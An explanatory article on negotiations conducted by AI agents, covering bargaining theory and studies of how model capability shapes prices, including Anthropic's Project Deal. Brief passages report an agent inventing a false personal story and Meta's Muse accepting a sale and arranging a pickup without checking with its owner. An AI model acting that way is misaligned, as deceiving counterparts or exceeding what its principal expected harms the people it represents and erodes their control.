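# Bargaining between AI agents: how model capability shapes the deals, and what it means for markets

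## What happens when two AI agents bargain, and what counts as a better deal?

Bargaining between AI agents is negotiation in which software makes the offers on both sides. An AI agent here is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, that acts for someone. It writes to the other party, names a price, accepts, or walks away. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Usually the two agents take turns sending text messages until one accepts the other's last offer or gives up. The principals bear the result, since their money and goods change hands. Most of the vocabulary economists developed for bargaining, long before language models existed, applies unchanged.

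It is not always obvious whom an agent works for. *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* (LaMontagne) describes a distinction that MIT researchers draw between agents that users bring themselves and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its users as a bowling alley lends shoes. A lent agent runs smoothly on its platform, but the platform designed it and has a reason to bias its choices. The definitions below assume an agent that tries to increase only its own principal's gain.

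### A chair, a seller and a buyer

Suppose a used chair is worth $30 to its seller and $70 to a buyer. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each should accept. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The $40 difference is the surplus the deal creates, and the price determines how they split it. At $55, the seller gains $25 and the buyer gains $15. At $35, the seller gains $5 and the buyer gains $35, but the total is still $40. At $75, the buyer would pay $5 more than the chair is worth to him. This would be a loss-making deal, one that leaves a party worse off than no deal.

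Reservation prices depend on outside options, meaning what each party can get if the talks fail. If a dealer offers the seller $45, she should no longer accept $40 from the buyer, so her reservation price rises to $45 and the surplus from selling to this buyer shrinks to $25. An agent can therefore help its principal before bargaining starts by searching for better offers elsewhere. The MIT researchers expect agents to compare thousands of options and negotiate with several sellers in parallel.

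Normally each side knows only its own limit. Economists call this private information, and most haggling tactics follow from it. A buyer's agent that knew the seller's limit was $30 would offer $31 and wait. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand marketplace for testing agents, the prompt includes the instruction "Avoid revealing your true ceiling or urgency." It also includes instructions to bid below the ceiling and leave weak deals, but not to lie for profit.

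Private information also makes a deal hard to judge from outside. An observer sees that the chair sold for $55, and perhaps what the seller first asked, but not the $30 or the $70. Researchers often use the price reduction rate instead, which is the discount as a percentage of the list price. It is a rough substitute, because a sale at $55 is a reduction of 8% from a list price of $60 but 31% from a list price of $80, although each party's gain is the same either way.

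A real case has the same difficulty. Clubic's *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards* describes an engineer, AJ Stuyvenberg, who had ChatGPT renegotiate his internet plan with the American provider Verizon. After a little over an hour of live chat, his monthly price fell from $94.99 to $69.99 and he received a $47.50 credit, saving him $347.50 over the year. But he also had an offer from Comcast for a faster connection at $50 a month. Compared with that outside option, he paid about $190 more over the year, so the deal was good only if avoiding the switch was worth that much to him.

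### Whether a deal happens, how much it creates, and who gets it

Accounts of AI negotiators tend to conflate three separate results: the share of negotiations that end in agreement (the deal rate), the surplus those agreements create, and how the two sides divide that surplus.

An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. An agent that accepts every offer has a perfect deal rate but may gain nothing for its principal. A seller's agent that insists on $65 for the chair earns its principal $35 when the buyer agrees, but if half of buyers walk away, the average gain is $17.50, less than the $20 from a certain sale at $50. The agent that insists on $65 does better only if the average leaves out the negotiations that failed.

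When the price of one chair is the only issue, any deal between $30 and $70 creates the same $40 surplus, and without a deal there is no surplus. Between those prices, each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. When the parties bargain over several issues, they can care about different things, and then the terms they choose affect the size of the surplus.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gives a small example of this in which Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. Jack's pen is worth 10 units to Bill and 1 to Jack. Jack's toy and knife are also worth more to Bill, and Bill's book is worth more to Jack. Trading just those four things would put Bill 18 units ahead and leave Jack no better off. In Nash's solution, Bill therefore also gives Jack a whip, a ball and a bat as payment within the same agreement. None of these is worth more to Jack than to Bill, so they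 don't add to the total gain, but they divide it more evenly, leaving Bill 12 units ahead and Jack 5.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which one language model, as buyer, bargained with another, as seller, over a quantity and a total payment. The quantity determines how much profit the two firms can make together, and the payment determines how they divide it. Only the buyer had private knowledge of demand. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit. Pooled across models, the buyers' share was 53.5%. These figures don't account for delay. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. If delay is costly, the extra rounds used up between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus, depending on how patient the two sides were. Liang and Xu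 assume this cost as a stress test, so the loss is not a forecast for real procurement.

### What theory predicts for two equal sides

We can say that an agent got more than it should only if we have some idea of what it should get. Nash's solution is the usual starting point. It assumes two highly rational people who know each other's preferences fully and have equal bargaining skill. Nash listed conditions for a reasonable outcome instead of modeling the haggling. The parties should not settle on one outcome if another would make both better off. Removing options they would not have chosen anyway should not change the result. If their positions are symmetrical, their gains should be equal.

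The only outcome that meets these conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two gains. For the chair, a price of $55 gives 25 × 15 = 375, and a price of $50 gives 20 × 20 = 400, which is the maximum. More generally, when money can change hands and each side values it in proportion to the amount, both get the same profit. The economist Rasmusen also derives an even split, but from the risk that talks break down. Whoever holds the larger share has more to lose and so has less reason to be tough.

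Capability means how strong a model is, by whatever measure a study uses, and a capability gap is the difference in capability between the two agents in a negotiation. When there is a gap, the agents are no longer equally skilled. Economists model unequal bargaining power by giving each side a weight. A seller with a weight of 62.5% would get $25 of the $40, which gives the $55 price. The weight describes the inequality but doesn't explain its cause.

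In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) modeled the haggling and found one source of unequal shares. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. If one refuses an offer, that player makes the next one, but a later deal is worth less to both. A discount factor measures each player's patience. With a factor of 0.9, a deal one round later is worth 90% of the same deal now. The first proposer's discount factor is d1, and the other player's is d2.

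The reasoning runs as follows. Let x be the share that the first proposer can claim, and y the share that the other player could claim if it were her turn to propose. To get an immediate yes, the first proposer must leave her as much as she would get by waiting, which is d2·y. So x = 1 − d2·y. The same argument from her side gives y = 1 − d1·x. Combining the two,

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

With d1 = 0.9 and d2 = 0.8, the first proposer's share is 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%. If the chair's seller is the more patient side and goes first, she gets $28.57 of the $40 and the price is $58.57. If the buyer goes first, the seller still gets about 64%. Going first is therefore worth about 7 percentage points here, and the rest of her lead comes from her greater patience. When both sides have a factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 52.6%, and the split approaches one half as both become more patient.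 Rubinstein also considered a fixed cost per round. In that version, a first proposer with the lower cost gets the whole surplus, however small the difference in costs, and one with the higher cost gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost for one round.

The prompt partly sets an AI agent's patience. Liang and Xu point out that delegation separates this patience from the principal's real cost of delay, so a firm in a hurry can deploy an agent that bargains as if it had plenty of time.

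The two theories also give different results for outside options. If the seller can fall back on the dealer's $45 offer, the equal split in Nash's solution moves from $50 to $57.50. In bargaining by alternating offers between two equally and very patient sides, the price stays near $50, because the seller's threat to leave for $45 is not credible. If the dealer offered $60, the buyer there would have to match it. An agent that mentions an alternative worse than the deal it could otherwise expect may therefore gain something or nothing, depending on which model is closer to how its counterpart behaves.

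Both theories assume that each side knows the other's limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when valuations are private and their possible ranges overlap, no voluntary bargaining procedure can bring about every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Their worked example applies to the chair if each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100. The best available procedure is then for both sides to name a price simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. Each side shades its price in its own favour. A seller who needs $30 asks for $45, a buyer with a limit of $70 offers $55, and they trade at $50. But a seller who needs $50 asks for about $58, and the same buyer still offers $55, so they miss a trade that would have produced a gain of $20. Because private limits make some missed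 deals unavoidable, a deal rate below 100% does not by itself show that the agents are incompetent.

### Where agents already negotiate

As of late 2026, bargaining between two AI agents with no person involved seems to happen mostly in experiments, such as Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where employees' agents traded real belongings. The reported commercial cases mostly put an agent opposite a person, and purchasing departments have used such agents the longest. In 2023, Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* described how Walmart used Pactum's chatbot to negotiate smaller contracts for equipment the retailer uses, not goods it sells. Pactum said the system negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once and saved Walmart 3% on average, but this vendor figure doesn't show what the suppliers gained or gave up. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals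 Humans Can’t* reports that Maersk and Vodafone also run AI negotiators at scale with binding terms, but gives no results for them.

People already use AI agents to bargain on second-hand marketplaces, and other agents are in trials. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a bargaining agent for sellers on Xianyu, Alibaba's resale platform in China, which thousands of individual sellers tried. In the developers' own evaluation, it had a deal rate of 69%, compared with 55% for a plain language model, but its average price was only about 15% of the way from the seller's floor to the list price. In June 2026 Xianyu was testing separate assistants for buyers and sellers with a limited group, according to 凤凰网科技's *闲鱼内测两大AI助手“鱼买买”“鱼卖卖”，丁健的AI版图复现* (2026). The buyer's assistant can ask a seller whether there is room to bargain, but this falls short of settling a price. The AI tools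 that Facebook Marketplace added in March suggest prices and answer questions about availability, according to PYMNTS's *Meta AI Writes Listings and Sets Prices for Facebook Marketplace Sellers* (2026), but they do not haggle. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September, can haggle. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reports that it accepted a low offer for a keyboard that Matt Robb had listed at CA$15, and arranged a pickup that he learned of only after the buyer had come and gone. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* later reported that Robb had chosen "Allow Always" when Muse asked for permission to send messages, but had expected it to check with him before accepting a particular offer.

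Assistants that haggle over household bills are the newest group, and the evidence for them is mostly anecdotal. NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a retired man in Houston whose Muse agent phoned companies to cancel one subscription and bargain down another, saving him about $500 a year. Meta says that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created Muse agents in the first month and a half, but nobody has published how many of those agents negotiate anything. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, the columnist's own agent had only offered to call his internet provider. Wajo, a smaller company whose agent negotiates healthcare costs, keeps people on call to finish the job, and its founder told CBS News, in *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, that such systems are "still very hybrid". Amazon,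 United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase bar agents from transacting for customers, while Walmart announced in October that shoppers could authorise agents and set them spending limits, as CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reported. Walmart's tools cover searching and buying, but not haggling.

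## How much does the stronger agent gain in a simulated sale?

Measuring how much a better language model earns its principal takes an experiment that changes the model and holds the rest of the negotiation fixed. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this for simulated consumer purchases, with nine models buying from and selling to one another. The stronger agent generally got the better price in both roles. A weak agent cost its principal far more as a seller than as a buyer, and the most quoted figure understates the weak seller's loss.

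### How each sale worked

Zhu and colleagues collected 100 real products with their list prices, covering electronic devices, motor vehicles and real estate, and drew 50 of them at random for the experiments. Because merchants rarely publish what they pay for their stock, the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that did not take part in the bargaining, to estimate each product's wholesale cost from its list price and specifications. For example, a Toyota Camry with a list price of $26,995 had an estimated cost of $21,596, or 80% of the list price.

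Both agents knew the list price and the product's features, but only the seller's agent knew the cost, and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. The researchers instructed the seller's agent to get the highest price it could without going below cost, and the buyer's agent to get the lowest price it could without going over budget. They gave neither agent much tactical advice, and they avoided tuning the prompts because they wanted to see how the models bargain by default.

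Every pair of agents negotiated over each product five times, with a different buyer budget each time. The budgets for the Camry were as follows.

| Buyer's budget | Amount for the Camry | Is there a price within both limits? |
|---|---|---|
| 120% of the list price | $32,394 | Yes |
| The list price | $26,995 | Yes |
| Midpoint of list price and cost | $24,295.50 | Yes |
| The cost | $21,596 | Only the cost itself, with no profit |
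| 80% of the cost | $17,276.80 | No |

Zhu and colleagues included the lowest budget to test whether agents would refuse a bad deal. The seller can earn a profit at only three of the five budgets, so a seller's agent that closes more than 60% of its negotiations must have closed some that earned its principal nothing or broke one side's limit.

The buyer's agent opened by expressing interest and asking whether there was room on the price. The two agents then took turns writing messages. After each message from the buyer's agent, GPT-4o judged whether the buyer had accepted the deal, rejected it or wanted to continue. A separate prompt extracted the current price from the seller's latest message, ignoring add-ons such as warranties. When GPT-4o judged that the buyer had accepted, the price on offer in that round became the sale price. Negotiations still open after 30 rounds counted as failures.

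The nine models were OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a common measure of its size). Each model played both buyer and seller against all nine, including a copy of itself. The 81 pairings, 50 products and five budgets gave 20,250 negotiations.

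The main measure was the price reduction rate, which is 7.4% if the Camry sells for $25,000. It applies to both agents, since a higher average is better for a buyer's agent and worse for a seller's agent. Zhu and colleagues could not measure the buyer's share of the surplus, because his budget is what he can spend, which may be more or less than the car is worth to him.

Zhu and colleagues also calculated each seller's relative profit. They added up price minus cost over all the sales a model completed, then divided by the same total for GPT-3.5, the least profitable seller. A failed negotiation adds nothing to the total, so relative profit, unlike the price reduction rate, penalises a seller that holds out too long.

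### Who got the better prices, and who made the most money

o3 was the strongest model on price overall. It won the largest discounts as a buyer and gave only small ones as a seller. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were close behind, and GPT-3.5 was the weakest in both roles.

The models ranked differently on profit. GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-R1 12 times as much, and most models around 9.6 times as much. These multiples are large mostly because GPT-3.5 earned so little. GPT-4.1's profit was only about 11% above DeepSeek-R1's and about 40% above the typical model's. When margins are thin, a moderately lower price removes most of the profit, and GPT-3.5 also made some sales below cost.

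GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made the most money because they adjusted to the buyer's budget and combined reasonable margins with a reasonable number of sales. GPT-4o-mini had the highest average profit per sale but completed few sales. Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, a law firm's summary of the study, puts the model's profit at about 26% of cost and its deal rate at about 37%. Since a profitable deal was possible in only 60% of negotiations, GPT-4o-mini closed at most about 62% of the deals it could have profited from. It was like the chair seller who insists on $65 and loses half her buyers. GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models closed more deals at thin margins. o3 was strong on price but had a below-average deal rate at every budget level.

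A later experiment suggests that sellers can get good prices and still close many deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The best-performing model had both the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. This experiment differed from Zhu and colleagues' in several ways, and in particular it gave every agent bargaining strategies written by experts, including advice on when to concede and when to leave. So the trade-off that Zhu and colleagues observed may come from models working from a short prompt. If so, an agent with high margins and few sales is probably conceding too late.

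Zhu and colleagues also found that the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 selling, the average price reduction rate varied by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyer models. With GPT-3.5 buying, it varied by up to 14.9 points between the best and worst seller models. They did not test why, but two features of the set-up could explain it.

One explanation is that the seller's agent has more information. It knows both the cost and the list price, and a normal sale must fall between them, while the buyer's agent knows only the list price. Even a very capable buyer's agent can't be sure whether "this is my final price" is true, while a capable seller's agent can keep refusing. The other explanation is that GPT-3.5 conceded so much as a seller that there was little left for a better buyer's agent to win.

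### Does size explain the advantage?

The nine models came from three companies and differed in age, size and training, so comparing them doesn't show what makes an agent strong. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with six versions of Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which bargained against one another and then against DeepSeek-R1. In both cases the larger versions tended to win bigger discounts as buyers and concede smaller ones as sellers. Because these versions differ mainly in size, this is the study's cleanest evidence that capability affects the price.

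Size was a poorer guide to negotiating performance across different model families. The researchers combined each model's results as buyer and seller into a single negotiation score and compared it with the model's parameter count and its results on three general tests. The score's correlation with size was 0.53, compared with 0.93 for MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), 0.87 for MATH (mathematics problems) and 0.80 for GPQA (hard science questions). GPT-3.5 is a large model from an older generation, which weakens the link with size, and the parameter count for GPT-4o-mini is an outside estimate. The comparison included no more than nine models, so the differences between the three tests mean little. Someone choosing between agents from different companies would probably still learn more from general test scores than from size.

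### What a mismatch costs each side

The tournament averages mix strong and weak opponents. To estimate the effect of a capability gap, Zhu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models as the weak ones, based on their tournament results. They first had DeepSeek-R1 bargain with a copy of itself as a baseline, then replaced either the buyer or the seller with a weak model. Because they chose the models by tournament performance, the comparison measures what a better negotiator gains. The evidence for a link to general capability comes from the size experiment and the test scores.

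For a fair comparison, the paper uses only the 39 cases in which all seven pairings reached a deal. The first five columns below give its results, and the percentage changes are recalculated from its average payments. The last column is an illustration that applies each price reduction rate to a product with a list price of 100 and an assumed cost to the seller of 80, the same proportion as for the Camry.

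| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Price reduction rate | Average payment | Change from baseline | Seller's profit if cost is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $1,423,090 | baseline | 13.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $1,452,699 | +2.1% | 17.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | $1,454,633 | +2.2% | 16.86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | $1,438,834 | +1.1% | 14.92 |
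| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $1,221,980 | −14.1% | 2.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | $1,314,796 | −7.6% | 6.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | $1,325,570 | −6.9% | 8.73 |

Buyers with a weak agent paid about 1 to 2% more than in the baseline, and sellers with a weak agent received about 7 to 14% less. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless worry most about consumers, who may use small models on their own devices against merchants with large models in the cloud. They argue that even a 2% loss would become significant over many purchases.

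The 2% looks less trivial next to the discount the buyer could have had. DeepSeek-R1 got 6.11% off the list price from its equal, while GPT-3.5 got 2.99% off, so the weak agent lost about half of the available discount. Its possible loss was also limited, because if the list price is 100 and an equal would pay 93.89, a buyer can overpay by at most 6.5% before reaching the list price. Some weak agents with generous budgets did pay more than the list price, but this was a separate failure. A seller with a cost of 80 can lose 14.8% of the same 93.89 before making a loss.

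Part of the difference between buyers and sellers comes from how far the price could move in each direction. GPT-3.5 gave up 51% of the most it could lose as a buyer and 81% of the most it could lose as a seller. Using a weak agent still cost sellers more than buyers, but the relative gap was smaller than the one between 2% and 14%.

### A 14% lower price is a much bigger loss of profit

Stanford HAI's summary *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that weak seller's agents lost up to 14% in profit, and Gilbert + Tobin repeat this. Zhu and colleagues also describe the change as reduced profit, writing that the seller "earns 14.13% less". But they calculated the figure from the average payment, so it is the fall in the price the seller received. Because the seller's cost stays the same, the percentage fall in profit would be larger.

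In the illustration, DeepSeek-R1 sells at 93.89 and keeps 13.89 after the cost of 80. GPT-3.5 sells at 82.65 and keeps 2.65. Its profit is 81% lower, almost six times the 14% loss a merchant might have expected from using a weak agent. Qwen2.5-14B, the best of the three weak sellers, keeps 8.73, which is 37% less than DeepSeek-R1.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumed cost. If the cost is 70, replacing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-3.5 cuts profit by 47%, from 23.89 to 12.65. If the cost is 85, GPT-3.5 sells at a loss. A cost of around 80 seems typical of the experiment. GPT-4o-mini earned an average of about 26% over cost, which is what a seller that always got the full list price would earn if the cost were 79% of that price. But a merchant with higher margins would lose a smaller fraction of its profit to a weak agent, and a discount retailer could lose all of it.

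The same arithmetic gives merchants a reason to pay for a good agent. When DeepSeek-R1 sells to GPT-3.5 instead of an equally capable buyer, the price rises from 93.89 to 97.01. The buyer may not notice a 3% increase on a single purchase, but it raises the merchant's profit by about 22%.

### How solid are these numbers?

The list prices are real, but the costs are GPT-4o's estimates. These estimates affect profit directly, and they also affect prices, because the seller's minimum and three of the five budgets depend on the cost. If GPT-4o put a product's cost too low, the seller's agent could accept a price that a real merchant would refuse, and the experiment would overstate the discount. The estimates for houses are especially doubtful, since an ordinary homeowner has no wholesale cost and judges an offer by what someone else would pay.

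The mismatch figures also rest on a small and selected sample. If each of the 39 cases is one product at one budget, they make up about 16% of the 250 negotiations that each pairing held. The sample includes only sales that all seven pairings closed, which were probably the easy ones, where the buyer had plenty of money. Across the whole experiment, discounts shrank as budgets grew, with a gap of nearly nine points between the highest and lowest average rates, so the sample may understate the discounts for buyers with tighter budgets. It also leaves out every sale that an agent failed to close, including any lost by bargaining too hard. A stronger agent that wins a better price in these 39 cases could still be worse for its principal if it loses enough other deals.

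Each pairing negotiated each product only once at each budget. Language models' answers usually vary somewhat between runs, so a gap as small as the 1.1% for Qwen2.5-14B as a buyer could be chance. The seller results are less likely to be chance, since all three weak models lost by a wide margin.

A third problem is that expensive houses dominate the averages. The average payment is about $1.4 million, in a sample that was meant to cover electronics and cars as well. In a dollar average, one house at that price counts as much as about 50 Camrys. The price reduction rates avoid this problem because they count a 5% discount on a laptop the same as a 5% discount on a house. Recalculating from those rates gives a price change of 1.1 to 3.3% for weak buyers and 5.5 to 12% for weak sellers. The conclusion still holds, but the penalty for buying through GPT-3.5 rises from 2.1% to 3.3%, and the penalty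 for selling through it falls from 14.1% to 12%. The recalculated figures are the better guide for someone buying a phone.

Bergemann and colleagues give another reason to look at cheap and expensive goods separately. They divided their products into five price tiers and found that strong models took a similar share of the surplus whether the item cost $20 or $2,000. Weaker models did well only on expensive items, where the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits was wide enough to absorb their mistakes. An average dominated by houses could therefore hide part of what weaker agents lose on everyday purchases. The recalculated figures for buyers fit this pattern, but GPT-3.5's results as a seller suggest the opposite.

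The sale prices are also somewhat uncertain. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a price mentioned in free conversation may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market. They removed this ambiguity by requiring their agents to make and accept offers through formal commands, whereas Zhu and colleagues relied on a model to interpret the chat. An occasional misreading would have little effect on a 14% gap but could matter for a 1% gap.

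The models date from roughly 2023 to 2025, and few people would now choose GPT-3.5 to bargain for them. Because the percentages compare models that newer ones have since overtaken, they are evidence that stronger agents get better deals, not an estimate of how much a weak agent would lose in late 2026. Newer models have shown the same pattern in at least one setting, Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, where GPT-5.2 did better than the smaller GPT-5-mini in either role. However, the more capable model did not reliably have an advantage when the two sides used models from different companies.

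## Does the advantage hold with real goods, and do the losers notice?

In the simulated sales, GPT-4o estimated the sellers' costs, the researchers set the buyers' budgets, and nobody wanted the cars. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when AI agents traded things that people owned. The participants were employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The more capable model again got better prices, both as seller and as buyer. Anthropic also concluded that people with the less capable agent did not seem to notice, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

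### Four markets for the same goods

Anthropic recruited 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office. Each talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers went into the agent's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before it starts work. Each volunteer had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned from sales and minus what it had spent.

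The agents traded in Slack, a workplace chat program. The software gave them turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer on someone else's, or close a deal. Anthropic set no fixed procedure for the bargaining. Once trading began, the agents agreed to prices without checking with the people they represented, who could not step in. Anthropic does not think agents should work this way outside an experiment. One agent, while arranging a free day out with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved house. This did no harm, but in a sale the same behavior could lead an agent to make a false statement on behalf of the person it represents.

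The company ran four of these markets at once, using the same interviews and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Opus. Capability here therefore means a model's tier in one company's range. The only real market was one of the all-Opus ones, and people met afterward to hand over their goods. Participants did not learn which market was real, or how the four differed, until they had answered a survey about all of them.

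Each item went through several markets, so the same bike, with the same owner, minimum price and instructions, could go on sale once through Opus and once through Haiku. Apart from the model, the two sales would then differ only by chance, for example in which agent had the first turn and who made an offer. In ordinary sales data, people with stronger agents might get more for their bikes because they own better bikes or know better what a bike is worth. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, but with only 69 people the two groups could still differ by luck.

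### Better prices, and more deals

In the real market, more than 500 items were listed and the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Across all four markets they closed 782 deals, at a median price of $12 and a mean of $20.05.

The table shows Anthropic's estimates of the difference Opus made compared with Haiku. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published estimates and p-values.

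| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Approximate range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.8 to 3.3 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | −0.2 to 13.5 | 0.057 |
| Price of the 44 items that each model sold once in the mixed markets | +$3.64 | $0.90 to $6.40 | 0.011 |
| Price when Opus is the seller's agent, all markets | +$2.68 | $0.30 to $5.10 | 0.030 |
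| Price when Opus is the buyer's agent, all markets | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 | 0.015 |

For the estimates in the last two rows, the researchers compared prices for the same item in different markets and separated the effect of the seller's model from that of the buyer's. Only the 161 items that sold more than once contribute to these estimates. The all-Opus markets don't allow a comparison between models, but they help establish each item's usual price.

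If the two price effects can be added together, the same item would cost about $5.13 more when Opus sells to Haiku than when Haiku sells to Opus. On a like-for-like basis, buying through Haiku instead of Opus costs $2.45 more. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but these averages cover different sets of goods, so more than half of the $5.55 gap probably comes from what the agents were trading.

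Anthropic fairly points out that a couple of dollars is meaningful when the median price is $12. The mean price is a better comparison, though, because $2.68 is an average across all items, including the expensive ones where an agent has more money to win or lose. The seller's advantage is about 13% of the mean price, and the buyer's is about 12%. The advantage is a larger share of the surplus. If a $12 item is worth $8 to its seller and $16 to its buyer, the surplus is $8, and a shift of $2.68 is about a third of it.

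The seller's figure is close to what Zhu and colleagues found for weak seller's agents in simulated sales, but the buyer's figure is larger than theirs, since weak buyer's agents in the simulation paid only about 1 to 3% more. One plausible reason is that both agents in the simulation could see the list price, which normally limited what a buyer would pay. A second-hand snowboard has no list price, so its owner's agent decides what to ask. If this is the reason, weak agents would cost buyers more in second-hand markets than in shops.

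Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals, which is a big difference because the average person in the real market took part in about 5.4, counting sales and purchases. Most of the extra deals were probably purchases. Each participant listed about eight items, so a 6.6-point higher chance of selling each one adds only about half a sale, and the effect on sales just missed statistical significance.

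Extra purchases are not obviously good for the principal. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. There is also little sign that the stronger agents created more trade overall. The real market, where every agent was Opus, had 186 deals. The three markets that didn't count averaged about 199, although two of them included Haiku agents. The comparison is rough because the third was also all-Opus. In the mixed markets, some of the Opus agents' extra deals may have been ones that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. If so, giving everyone Opus would not give everyone two more deals.

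### The broken bicycle

Anthropic's main example is a folding bike, about ten years old and in need of repair, that Celine sold to Rowan. Rowan had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

In the conversation Anthropic published, both agents ran on Opus. Rowan's agent posted that it would take any bike and could spend up to $100. Celine's agent asked for $75. Rowan's agent pointed to the tires and the latch and offered $55, Celine's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65. When Haiku sold the same bike for Celine to the same buyer, the price was $38, so Celine would have received $27 less.

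Opus did not bargain especially well here. Rowan's agent told the whole market its spending limit, the kind of mistake the *BazaarBench* prompt warns against. Celine's agent could read that limit but asked for $25 less, then came down another $10. The difference between the two prices seems to come more from how cheaply Haiku sold the bike than from any clever move by Opus.

The $27 difference is about ten times the average effect for a seller, so the bike is an extreme case. Anthropic's other example, a lab-grown ruby, is similar. Opus asked $60 for it and several buyers bid the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and a buyer talked it down to $35. The asking prices account for $20 of the $30 difference.

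### What "did not notice" rests on

After trading ended, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rate individual deals and rank the four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 69 participants, 61 did the ranking and 52 finished the survey. Participants did not know which model had represented them in each market.

The fairness ratings were almost identical, averaging 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. The scale runs from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so 4 means fair. An average near 4 can mean that every deal seemed fair, or that deals seemed unfair in opposite directions and cancelled out. If the ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, the ratings would average near 4 even if people noticed every bad deal, because a Haiku agent that sold too cheaply would pull the average one way and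 one that paid too much would pull it the other way. If the ends stand for the person answering and the other side, the near-identical averages are much better evidence that people didn't notice when their agent got them a worse deal.

People rated their satisfaction with deals made by their Opus agents 0.217 points higher on a 7-point scale (p = 0.378). This result is compatible with no difference, but also with a difference as large as 0.7 points.

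The ranking is the most direct test because people compared what they got in each market. It includes only the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.345). The sample is too small to show whether people really prefer the Opus result. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer it for statistical significance, and even if 70% of people in general preferred it, a group of 28 would reach that threshold only about half the time.

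The small sample is therefore enough to explain the ranking. Low stakes probably also played a part, since with five or six deals per person and about $2.50 lost on each, having Haiku would cost someone around $14 over the week. People ranking whole bundles would also care about which things they got. Someone might reasonably prefer the market where they got a book they had long meant to read, even if their agent overpaid by $3.

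Some people may not have minded getting a worse deal. One participant told Claude that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice, not as a haggler, and that he saw the market as a chance to help people take up hobbies. A low selling price was hardly a loss to him. But few people would feel the same about a salary or a house.

The only real market was all-Opus, so none of the 69 participants lost out because of Haiku, and Celine never handed over her bike for $38. People didn't know which of the four results was real when they answered the survey, so they had some reason to take them all seriously. But they were judging possible results, which is different from discovering that they had been paid too little.

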